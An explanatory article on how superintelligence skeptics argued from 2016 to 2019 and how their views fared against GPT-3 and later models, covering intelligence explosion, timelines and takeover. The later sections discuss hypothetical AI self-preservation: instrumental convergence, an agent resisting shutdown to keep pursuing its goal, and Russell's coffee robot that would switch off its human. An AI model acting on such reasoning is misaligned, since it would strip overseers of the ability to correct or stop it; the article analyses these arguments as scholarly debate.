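# How the superintelligence skeptics of the late 2010s revised or defended their views after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, 2016 to 2026

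## What superintelligence, intelligence explosion and language models mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and it reached a wide public in 2014. Over the next few years, some scientists and writers argued that the idea made no sense, and others that such machines were very far off or would pose no danger. From 2020 on, computer programs that produce text improved faster than most of these critics had expected. People on both sides tend to use the main terms of the debate loosely, so this section defines them.

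### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the word to a mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every human only at chess does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning an AI as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, so a forecast of its arrival is only as clear as the definition it uses.

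The British mathematician Irving John Good described an intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later term "singularity" to this paper. Good imagined a machine that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody built one, but his argument does not depend on the date.

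Bostrom described the same loop in a 2009 essay for the website Edge. A machine that people can easily modify creates a smarter version of itself, the smarter version does the same, and each cycle takes less time than the one before. He thought that once the loop started, reaching superintelligence might take weeks or even hours. He was far less sure when it would start, and thought human-level AI could take anywhere from a couple of decades to centuries.

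In the 2014 book he put the argument as a ratio. The speed at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, *O* (he called this "optimization power"), divided by the difficulty of improving it, *R* ("recalcitrance"):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so *O* rises along with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* from then on and *R* stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, the increases in *O* and *R* cancel, so intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends largely on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder.

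*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), an admiring review of the book, collected three early doubts about this step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studied the history of technological progress, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between the money spent on a technology and the speed at which it improves, which raises doubts about the *O* in the ratio. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that progress in AI might stall because problems grow exponentially more complex. Computers would then be about as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. All three accepted that superintelligence was a meaningful idea but disputed how it could come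 about.

Bostrom's other main claim concerned control. In this debate, a takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control against human wishes. Bostrom's case for taking that danger seriously rests on two premises. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, care only about counting blades of grass. The second, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give a capable agent reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources. The grass-counter has no interest in power, but it cannot count once its owner switches it off, and it could count more with more equipment. On this view, an AI could be dangerous without malice or any wish to dominate.

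The book appeared in Britain in July 2014 and was on the New York Times list of best-selling science books by August. That month the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He gave a short version of Good's argument, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), that the technology would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. In January 2015 more than 150 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter that called for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for such research. Newspapers and websites ran rebuttals, but Brundage complained that many of them missed the point by listing things that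 current AI could not do. Bostrom had already granted that highly capable systems might be decades away and had argued that safety research would need the time.

### How a language model works

In 2015 nobody knew what kind of program might lead towards human-level AI. By the early 2020s most of the argument was about one kind, the large language model. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment.

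Training works roughly like this. Software splits text into words and fragments of words. The network receives a passage, such as "The capital of France is", and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the fragment that did come next more probable, and repeats this with an enormous number of other passages. To write, the trained network predicts the next fragment in the same way, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The network learns the rules of grammar and the capitals of Europe to the extent that they help it predict the next word, without anyone entering them by hand.

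Scaling means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters, without a new design. One reason developers trusted it is that the gains in prediction are so regular. The engineers behind OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fitted a simple curve to their smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next word, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the error that would remain however much computing power was used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and predicted GPT-4's final error with high accuracy. Prediction error is not the same as ability. OpenAI could also forecast GPT-4's results on some programming exercises this way, but reported that other abilities remained hard to predict.

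### From GPT-3 to agents

GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI, appeared in May 2020 and was a test of scaling. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, while GPT-2, its functionally similar predecessor, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Earlier models typically needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each new task. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples typed before the question, with no change to its parameters.

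In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 made-up words with definitions and had it use each one in a sentence. Told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". Brown and colleagues tested five such words in one sitting, discarded nothing, and judged every use correct or at least plausible. This demonstrated the ability, but five sentences are hardly enough to measure it. They also left open whether a model given examples learns the task from them or recognises one it met in training, a question that recurs throughout the later dispute. However, GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

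ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, let anyone converse with a model of the same family for free. To train it, people wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model. Further training pushed the model towards the kind of answer they preferred (OpenAI, 2022). In one of the company's examples, a user asks about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. An earlier OpenAI model's answer was that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's included the correction that he died in 1506. The underlying model had finished training early in 2022, so much of what astonished people that winter was months old, but the conversational format was new and far more people could see it. OpenAI warned in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong.

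GPT-4, released in March 2023, was best known at first for passing exams. OpenAI reported that it scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, and placed it in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. A re-analysis by Martinez (2023), which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises, put GPT-4 lower, at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it was at only the 15th percentile of those attorneys. Even on these figures, the improvement over GPT-3.5 was large. GPT-4's abilities were also very uneven. It earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam but rated below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

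Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them, and abandons approaches that fail, so using more computing power while it answers can improve the result. The o1 models could solve most of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while OpenAI's previous general-purpose model had failed most of them.

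Agents became ordinary products in 2025. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A language model proposes an action, conventional software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as text for the next step. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could fill in web forms and order groceries. Over 2025 and 2026 developers gave agents longer jobs, especially in programming, where an agent can read code, change it, run the tests and fix what fails.

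### Who counts as a late-2010s skeptic

The word "skeptic" here covers people who argued in public between 2016 and early 2020 that superintelligence was incoherent, remote or harmless. It says nothing about their opinion of AI in general, and several of them built AI systems for a living. Hanson, Grace and Bengio fall outside the definition on the strength of the doubts above, which date from 2014 and 2015. So do people who first took up the subject after ChatGPT. The main figures are these:

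- François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, wrote Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks, and in 2019 published the ARC puzzle test.
- Yann LeCun led AI research at Facebook and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on neural networks.
- Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, was the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine.
- Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, took up the fear of AI in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book on human progress.
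- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a 2019 book that people overestimate what AI can do. In the same book she described the fear of her mentor, Douglas Hofstadter, that AI would turn human beings into relics.
- Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He had signed the 2015 open letter, but thought that one-sided media coverage of the risks was unfair to the field.
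- Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

### Four questions

These people disagreed with Bostrom at different points, and often with each other. Their views are easier to compare as answers to four questions:

1. The concept question: does the idea of a machine far beyond humans in nearly every kind of thinking make sense at all?
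2. The timeline question: when will AGI arrive?
3. The explosion question: once AI systems can design better AI systems, will rapid, self-feeding growth in ability follow?
4. The takeover question: would capable machines seek control against human wishes?

The questions are partly related. Someone who thinks superintelligence is an incoherent idea is unlikely to expect an intelligence explosion that produces it, but can still predict when AGI will arrive under some definition of human-level ability. Better exam results from a new model are direct evidence about when AGI will arrive. They are evidence about an explosion only if the new ability helps with AI research, and they are very weak evidence of what a machine would do to avoid shutdown.

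Marta Lind is an invented skeptic, an engineering professor who tells an interviewer in 2018 that superintelligence is a coherent idea, that AGI is a century away, that there will be no intelligence explosion because new chip factories take years to build, and that a machine will not seek control unless somebody designs it to. In late 2024 she tries a reasoning model on exam problems she wrote for her students. It solves nearly all of them, and she moves her date for AGI to 2040. She keeps her other three views, because chip factories still take years to build and she learned nothing from the exam about what machines seek. A newspaper could accurately report that Lind had changed her mind about AI, but readers would be wrong to conclude that she now feared a takeover.

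## 2016 to 2019: the case that superintelligence is a confused or distant idea

Few real skeptics kept the four questions as separate as Lind does. Kevin Kelly combined several of them in an April 2017 essay, published in the online magazine *Backchannel* and posted on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He wrote that people who feared a takeover by superhuman AI relied on five assumptions for which he could find no evidence, and he offered a counter-claim to each.

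### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kelly began by claiming that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Bostrom had drawn intelligence as a line with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. Kelly thought this as wrong as the old picture of evolution as a ladder. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because they think in such different ways. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is beyond any person, and pocket calculators already beat people at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI systems to exceed people in many more ways, but predicted that no single one would do everything better than people.

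A blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every major league center fielder is far better at the job than the blogger because the player is better at each skill. Likewise, a machine that beat people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than people, no matter how many dimensions there were. This refutes the charge that the idea is "meaningless", since Bostrom required only superiority in practically every field, which doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly could still be right that no one machine will achieve that superiority, which is a claim about engineering.

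He made the prediction because he thought humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs will not either. He argued that evolution shaped the human mind for survival on this planet, so it sits in one corner of the space of possible minds. Designing a mind involves trade-offs, he thought, and one that does everything will, like a Swiss army knife, do each job worse than a specialised tool. This trade-off is real for a device of fixed size, but a computer with enough memory can hold a chess program and a translation program without making either worse. The Princeton blogger thought machine intelligence might always be a bundle of such programs.

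Kelly also argued that cost would stop engineers from reproducing human thought in another material. People who think this is possible often cite the Church-Turing thesis, which they take to mean that any general-purpose computer can run any process that a brain runs. Kelly answered that this holds only with unlimited memory and time. He argued that a silicon machine running in real time would think differently from a brain, and that copying the brain in living tissue would make less sense than having a child. Even if he was right, his argument does little to rule out superintelligence, because a machine can outperform people without thinking as they do.

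The fourth counter-claim was that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. Kelly reasoned that space, time and speed are all finite, so reasoning probably is too, and he asked why the limit could not be at or slightly above the human level. However, an intelligence explosion requires only that the limit be well above the human level. Kelly also listed possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, including a human mind that runs faster and what is in effect Good's machine, a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

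Kelly also denied that AI was improving exponentially. The money and computing power going into it were growing exponentially, but he could find nobody with evidence that the results were. He asked Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting exponential progress, who replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more work, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kurzweil still expected human-level AI in 2029, but Kelly considered the steady pace he described almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

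The last counter-claim, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, is the strongest. Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that a shortage of intelligence is all that holds progress back. Working out how cells age takes experiments, and cells respond at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out. Kelly argued that inventing a better mind likewise takes data and trial and error as well as thought. This does not make superintelligence impossible, but it counts heavily against Bostrom's timescale of weeks or hours wherever a step needs a laboratory. It counts less against research that runs entirely on computers, as much AI research does.

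Kelly admitted that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else. He also agreed with OpenAI's wider aim of engineering friendly AI.

### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

François Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion in an essay dated 27 November 2017 on his website. He criticized the scenario in which a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than humans at solving problems in general, sets off Good's loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. That December, he responded to the essay almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

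Chollet first argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a situation. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus, and that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long.

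Yudkowsky answered the theorem with a rule for predicting coin tosses that goes back to the eighteenth century. After *M* heads and *N* tails from a coin of unknown bias, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule can estimate the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. A person is more general still. Shown heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a person soon spots the pattern and predicts almost perfectly, while Laplace's rule only estimates that a third of the tosses are heads. The no-free-lunch theorem shows only that none of these methods would beat a guess of 50% if every possible sequence of tosses were equally likely. The real world contains patterns, and some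 methods find more of them than others.

The reply is decisive against the use of the theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected to that use in a blog post called *Quickies*, calling the theorem trivial and saying that citing it about the limits of AI was not a promising sign. The reply does not refute the milder claim that every intelligence has some specialisation, which Yudkowsky accepted. By September 2019 Chollet was defending the milder claim himself, saying in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Keras, Deep Learning, and the Progress of AI*, that all intelligent systems have some degree of generality but always specialise in one category of problems.

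Chollet next argued that people's surroundings limit what they achieve more than their brains do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago learned no writing and met few intellectual challenges, and children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. If brainpower mattered most, he said, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world, but they do not. He inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in modern society, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. While summarizing this argument, Aaronson broke off to ask about von Neumann, Newton and Einstein.

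Yudkowsky objected more generally that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a very different design could do. Somebody who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would never have predicted a walk on the Moon. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017. Without studying any human games, it played against itself for three days and became far better than any human player, although people had been building up knowledge of Go for centuries.

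The comparison with chimpanzees works because Chollet's evidence came entirely from within the human range. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example. Go has a few fixed rules, so a computer can easily simulate millions of games against itself exactly, but it cannot simulate a disease or an economy that way. Yudkowsky anticipated this distinction between Go and the wider world and asked why anyone should accept it. Kelly's argument about experiments gives one reason to accept it.

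Chollet's third step was to argue that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people. He argued that no single person could build an AI, that civilisation as a whole will do it over a long time, and that one AI will be no more able than one person to build its own successor. The best answer came from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, because he granted much of the premise. He agreed that individuals rarely change history through intelligence alone. But civilisation has made progress, he argued, so even if intelligence belongs to the group, a computer that simulated a large population of average humans at high speed would accelerate scientific discovery.

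### Chollet on self-improving systems

The rest of the essay dealt with the self-improvement loop. Chollet agreed that systems can improve themselves and said examples are everywhere. Factory robots can make better factory robots, and an army can conquer the means to raise a larger one. He argued that such systems do not explode because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck and provokes opposition from outside. In the 2019 interview he compared the process to an engine that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. The engine never reaches infinite speed because air resistance grows until it holds the engine at some top speed.

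Chollet's main example was science. Science produces better computers and instruments, which in turn speed up science, so he considered it the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Yet he saw no explosion in scientific progress. He wrote that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. On the podcast he cited work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had asked experts to rate the importance of past discoveries and, by Chollet's account, found that the ratings stayed flat over time in every discipline. He attributed this to easy discoveries coming first. Later researchers must learn more before they can contribute, need more expensive equipment, and spend more time coordinating.

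The two computer scientists who replied disagreed about whether scientific progress was linear. Yudkowsky largely accepted that it had been in recent times but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to find inside a single machine. Barak thought that science was speeding up. Neither offered a measurement of scientific progress to set against Chollet's. Yudkowsky had a better answer to Chollet's wider claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant multiple in each period, since the world economy has done roughly that for a long time. This example refutes the claim as Chollet wrote it, but it is not evidence for an intelligence explosion, because growth of a few percent a year is exponential and still slow.

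Bostrom's ratio of effort *O* to difficulty *R* makes it clearer what Chollet's example can settle. Suppose he is right that effort in science grows exponentially while progress stays steady. Difficulty must then grow exponentially too. Since accumulated progress *I* rises steadily over time, difficulty also rises exponentially with *I*, at some rate *k*:

$$R \propto e^{kI}$$

Now let AI systems do the research, and suppose that each unit of progress multiplies the effort they can supply, at some rate *m*. Then:

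$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R} \propto e^{(m-k)I}$$

Progress slows down if *m* is smaller than *k*, continues at a constant rate if they are equal, and accelerates if *m* is larger. The history of science provides evidence about *k*, but Chollet had no evidence about *m* because no AI system in 2017 could do research. He could still reply that no amount of effort can remove some bottlenecks, such as Kelly's slow cells.

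Yudkowsky made a guess that bears on *m* by imagining AI researchers' brains running a thousand times faster, with nothing new except time to think. Allowing for slow computer experiments, he thought progress might speed up fiftyfold, and he asked how Chollet could then say that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Any large number would support his point. In 2019 Chollet suggested that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. This gives Yudkowsky some support, because if Chollet is right, the linear trend comes partly from spending choices that a self-improving machine might make differently. The philosopher David Thorstad later developed the argument from diminishing returns much more carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

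Chollet first called the essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", and Aaronson objected most strongly to the word "impossibility". He found valuable criticisms in the essay but nothing close to what computer scientists require before they call something impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unjustified as Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. The title is now "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", and Chollet seems never to have said publicly when or why he changed it. The essay still had its old title when Yudkowsky, Aaronson and Barak responded to it in December 2017. Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine, cited the old title in November 2018, though it may have copied an old reference. The new word fits what Chollet said on the podcast, where he called his view an intuition and said he wasn't trying to prove anything.

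### Pinker and Mitchell on general intelligence

Steven Pinker's objection in *Enlightenment Now* was close to Kelly's. He described AGI as a fantasy, a kind of elixir that solves any problem. Real intelligence, in his view, is a set of devices, each with knowledge about how to reach certain goals. He argued that people gain that knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against the world, and that a faster computer does not remove the need for tests. This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but Bostrom had described something much less than that, and the baseball example is as good a reply to Pinker as it is to Kelly. Pinker's separate argument about motives was part of the dispute of 2018 and 2019 over whether machines would wish to dominate.

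Melanie Mitchell had a different complaint. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, published in October 2019, explains how the AI of the time worked and where it failed. For example, researchers could make an image-recognition program mistake a school bus for an ostrich by changing the picture in ways no person would notice. She took such errors as signs that the programs did not understand what they processed. Her New York Times essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019), adapted partly from the book, discusses the superintelligent machines that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell feared.

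Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that restores the atmosphere by eliminating the human race. Mitchell pointed out that such a machine would far exceed people in general wisdom and social skills, as Bostrom's definition requires, and keep a computer's speed and precision, yet lack common sense. She doubted that one machine could combine these qualities. Human intelligence is tightly integrated, she argued, and emotions, biases and a sense of self may be part of what makes it general. She cited Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons do elaborate calculations, but people cannot use them to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might have no better access to its own circuits.

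Hofstadter's point explains why fast hardware does not guarantee a fast mind. It is weaker as an argument about danger, because a program that cannot add by itself can use a calculator, as people do, and much faster. Mitchell wrote that she could not prove that general intelligence requires human limitations, but she used the same idea to answer the takeover question. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals while living in human society, so common sense and social judgment would restrain it. That follows only if general intelligence must include humane values. Bostrom had used his grass-counter to argue that it need not, and no generally intelligent machine existed to test either claim.

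### The claim that superintelligence is far off

Mitchell also wrote that generally intelligent AI was many decades away, if not centuries. Others rested more of their case on dates. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honour for researchers with a long record of important work. He published the results that September in MIT Technology Review (2016). The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the 193 fellows when we would achieve it. Eighty replied, and AI Impacts, in *Etzioni 2016 survey*, lists their answers:

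| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but the survey had not asked them about that. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so his answer had been used as evidence that experts were not worried. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, Dafoe and Russell criticised the survey's design and found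 its results similar to those of an earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller. Etzioni had presented his survey as a correction to that one. He wrote a constructive response and apologised.

Dafoe and Russell were right on both points. "More than 25 years" covers a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2045 and one who expects it in 2500. Even a reliable date would not settle the takeover question. The survey does show that, of the leading researchers who replied in 2016, very few expected superintelligence within a generation and a quarter expected it never to come.

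In "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI" (September 2017), Rodney Brooks criticised common mistakes in forecasting. One is to infer general competence from a single performance. A person who can describe a photograph of people playing Frisbee can also say how far a Frisbee flies, but a program that labels the photograph cannot. Another is to expect exponential growth to continue forever. The storage on a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone on sale held 256 because few customers wanted more. Brooks also complained that people imagine future AI as magic with no known limits, which makes it impossible to argue against any claim about it.

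These are sound warnings against careless forecasts, but they don't include a date. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, Brooks chose 2200 as the year by which AGI would have an even chance of existing. On the risk of AI takeover, he thought mildly unpleasant machines would come before dangerous ones, giving people time to change the technology.

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known remark of this kind in 2015, when he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, from which he adapted the article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He thought a closer comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people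 would breathe there. Russell's comparison is more accurate, because companies were already spending heavily to build more general AI, while nobody was settling Mars. Ng's remark is still a reasonable judgment about priorities for anyone who is sure the danger is centuries away.

### Where each skeptic stood at the end of 2019

Yann LeCun gave his views in interviews. In 2015 he said that progress that looks exponential usually levels off, and in 2017 that AI was not even close to the general intelligence of a rat. By 2019 he was objecting to the term AGI because human intelligence is itself specialised. That September he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve and so has no impulse to dominate. Etzioni had rejected the dystopian vision of AI on a similar ground, saying that it "equates intelligence with autonomy" (quoted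 in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015).

In the table, a dash means that the person seems to have taken no clear public position by the end of 2019.

| Person | Does the concept make sense? | When will AGI arrive? | Will there be an explosion? | Would machines seek control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | No: "smarter than humans" means nothing | — | Very unlikely | A remote possibility; build friendly AI anyway |
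| Chollet | Partly: human-level AI is possible, but no intelligence is fully general | Not close; no date | No: bottlenecks keep progress roughly linear | Declined to predict; worried about companies and governments using AI to control people |
| Pinker | No: AGI is a fantasy of unlimited powers | — | No: knowledge requires tests, which take time | No: intelligence does not bring a wish for power |
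| Mitchell | Doubtful: intelligence without human limitations may be a myth | Many decades, if not centuries | Doubtful: called it speculation | No: common sense and values would restrain them |
| Etzioni | Used Bostrom's definition without objecting | Superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | — | No: intelligence is not autonomy |
| Brooks | Objected to treating future AI as magic | Even chance by 2200 | Doubtful: exponential growth stops | Unlikely: milder machines would give warning |
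| LeCun | Objected to the term AGI | Far off; no date | Doubtful: growth levels off | No: machines have no evolved impulse to dominate |
| Ng | — | Far future; no date | — | Too remote to work on |

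## 2018 to 2019: the argument that machines would have no wish to dominate

Mitchell expected common sense to hold an intelligent machine back. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun thought it would have no wish for power in the first place. Pinker made his case in *Enlightenment Now* and in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an adaptation from the book. Zador and LeCun made theirs in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published on 26 September 2019. Both versions come to roughly the same argument, the no-drive-to-dominate argument:

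1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. People want to survive and to dominate rivals because natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted these things.
3. Engineers design AI systems, so natural selection has not given the systems any such wants.
4. An intelligent machine will therefore want power only if somebody designs it to.
5. A takeover that nobody intended is therefore very unlikely.

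Pinker had made a sharper version of this argument in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker thought AI might equally develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. In the book he compared the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

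Zador and LeCun took their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

These animals are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but Bostrom had never denied that. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) also separated intelligence from goals, and his fear rested on instrumental convergence. If he is right, a machine can seek power as a means to some other goal, like the grass-counter, so the lack of a built-in wish for power does not rule out a takeover. Zador and LeCun did not discuss this possibility in their essay.

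Pinker also discussed the related danger that a machine might pursue a badly chosen goal too literally, such as flooding a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called such scenarios self-refuting because they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand an instruction. His point about testing is serious. His point about understanding conflicts with his own argument that intelligence does not supply goals, because doing what the speaker meant is itself a goal. A machine could understand that nobody wants a flood and still cause one by keeping the water level steady.

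Pinker also recalled that in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. Russell (2016) had already objected in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that people who propose switching the machines off talk as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that.

### The exchange of October 2019

LeCun posted a link to the essay on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the discussion. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began with the point missing from the essay. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because that would interfere with making money.

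Stuart Russell put this in mathematical form. He described a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

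LeCun replied that he understood the argument but that it applied only in a fantasy world, where people smart enough to design superintelligent machines give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can switch it off then. Designers would build safeguards into the objective, he argued, and a way to add more if the machine behaved badly. Even if these failed, a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared the fear to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

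The claim about the second machine is the weakest of these. A specialised program wins at chess because the rules limit what the opponent can do, and an escaped superintelligence would face no such limits. The defending machine would also need a safe objective of its own. LeCun's point about the coffee is correct but applies only to tasks that end, and even then the robot has a reason to protect itself until it finishes.

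Zador doubted that a robot's best plan would be to kill the human who might switch it off. He argued that killing people invites retaliation, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid. Russell's reply meets Zador's objection, because a takeover requires only that people lose control permanently, not that anyone dies.

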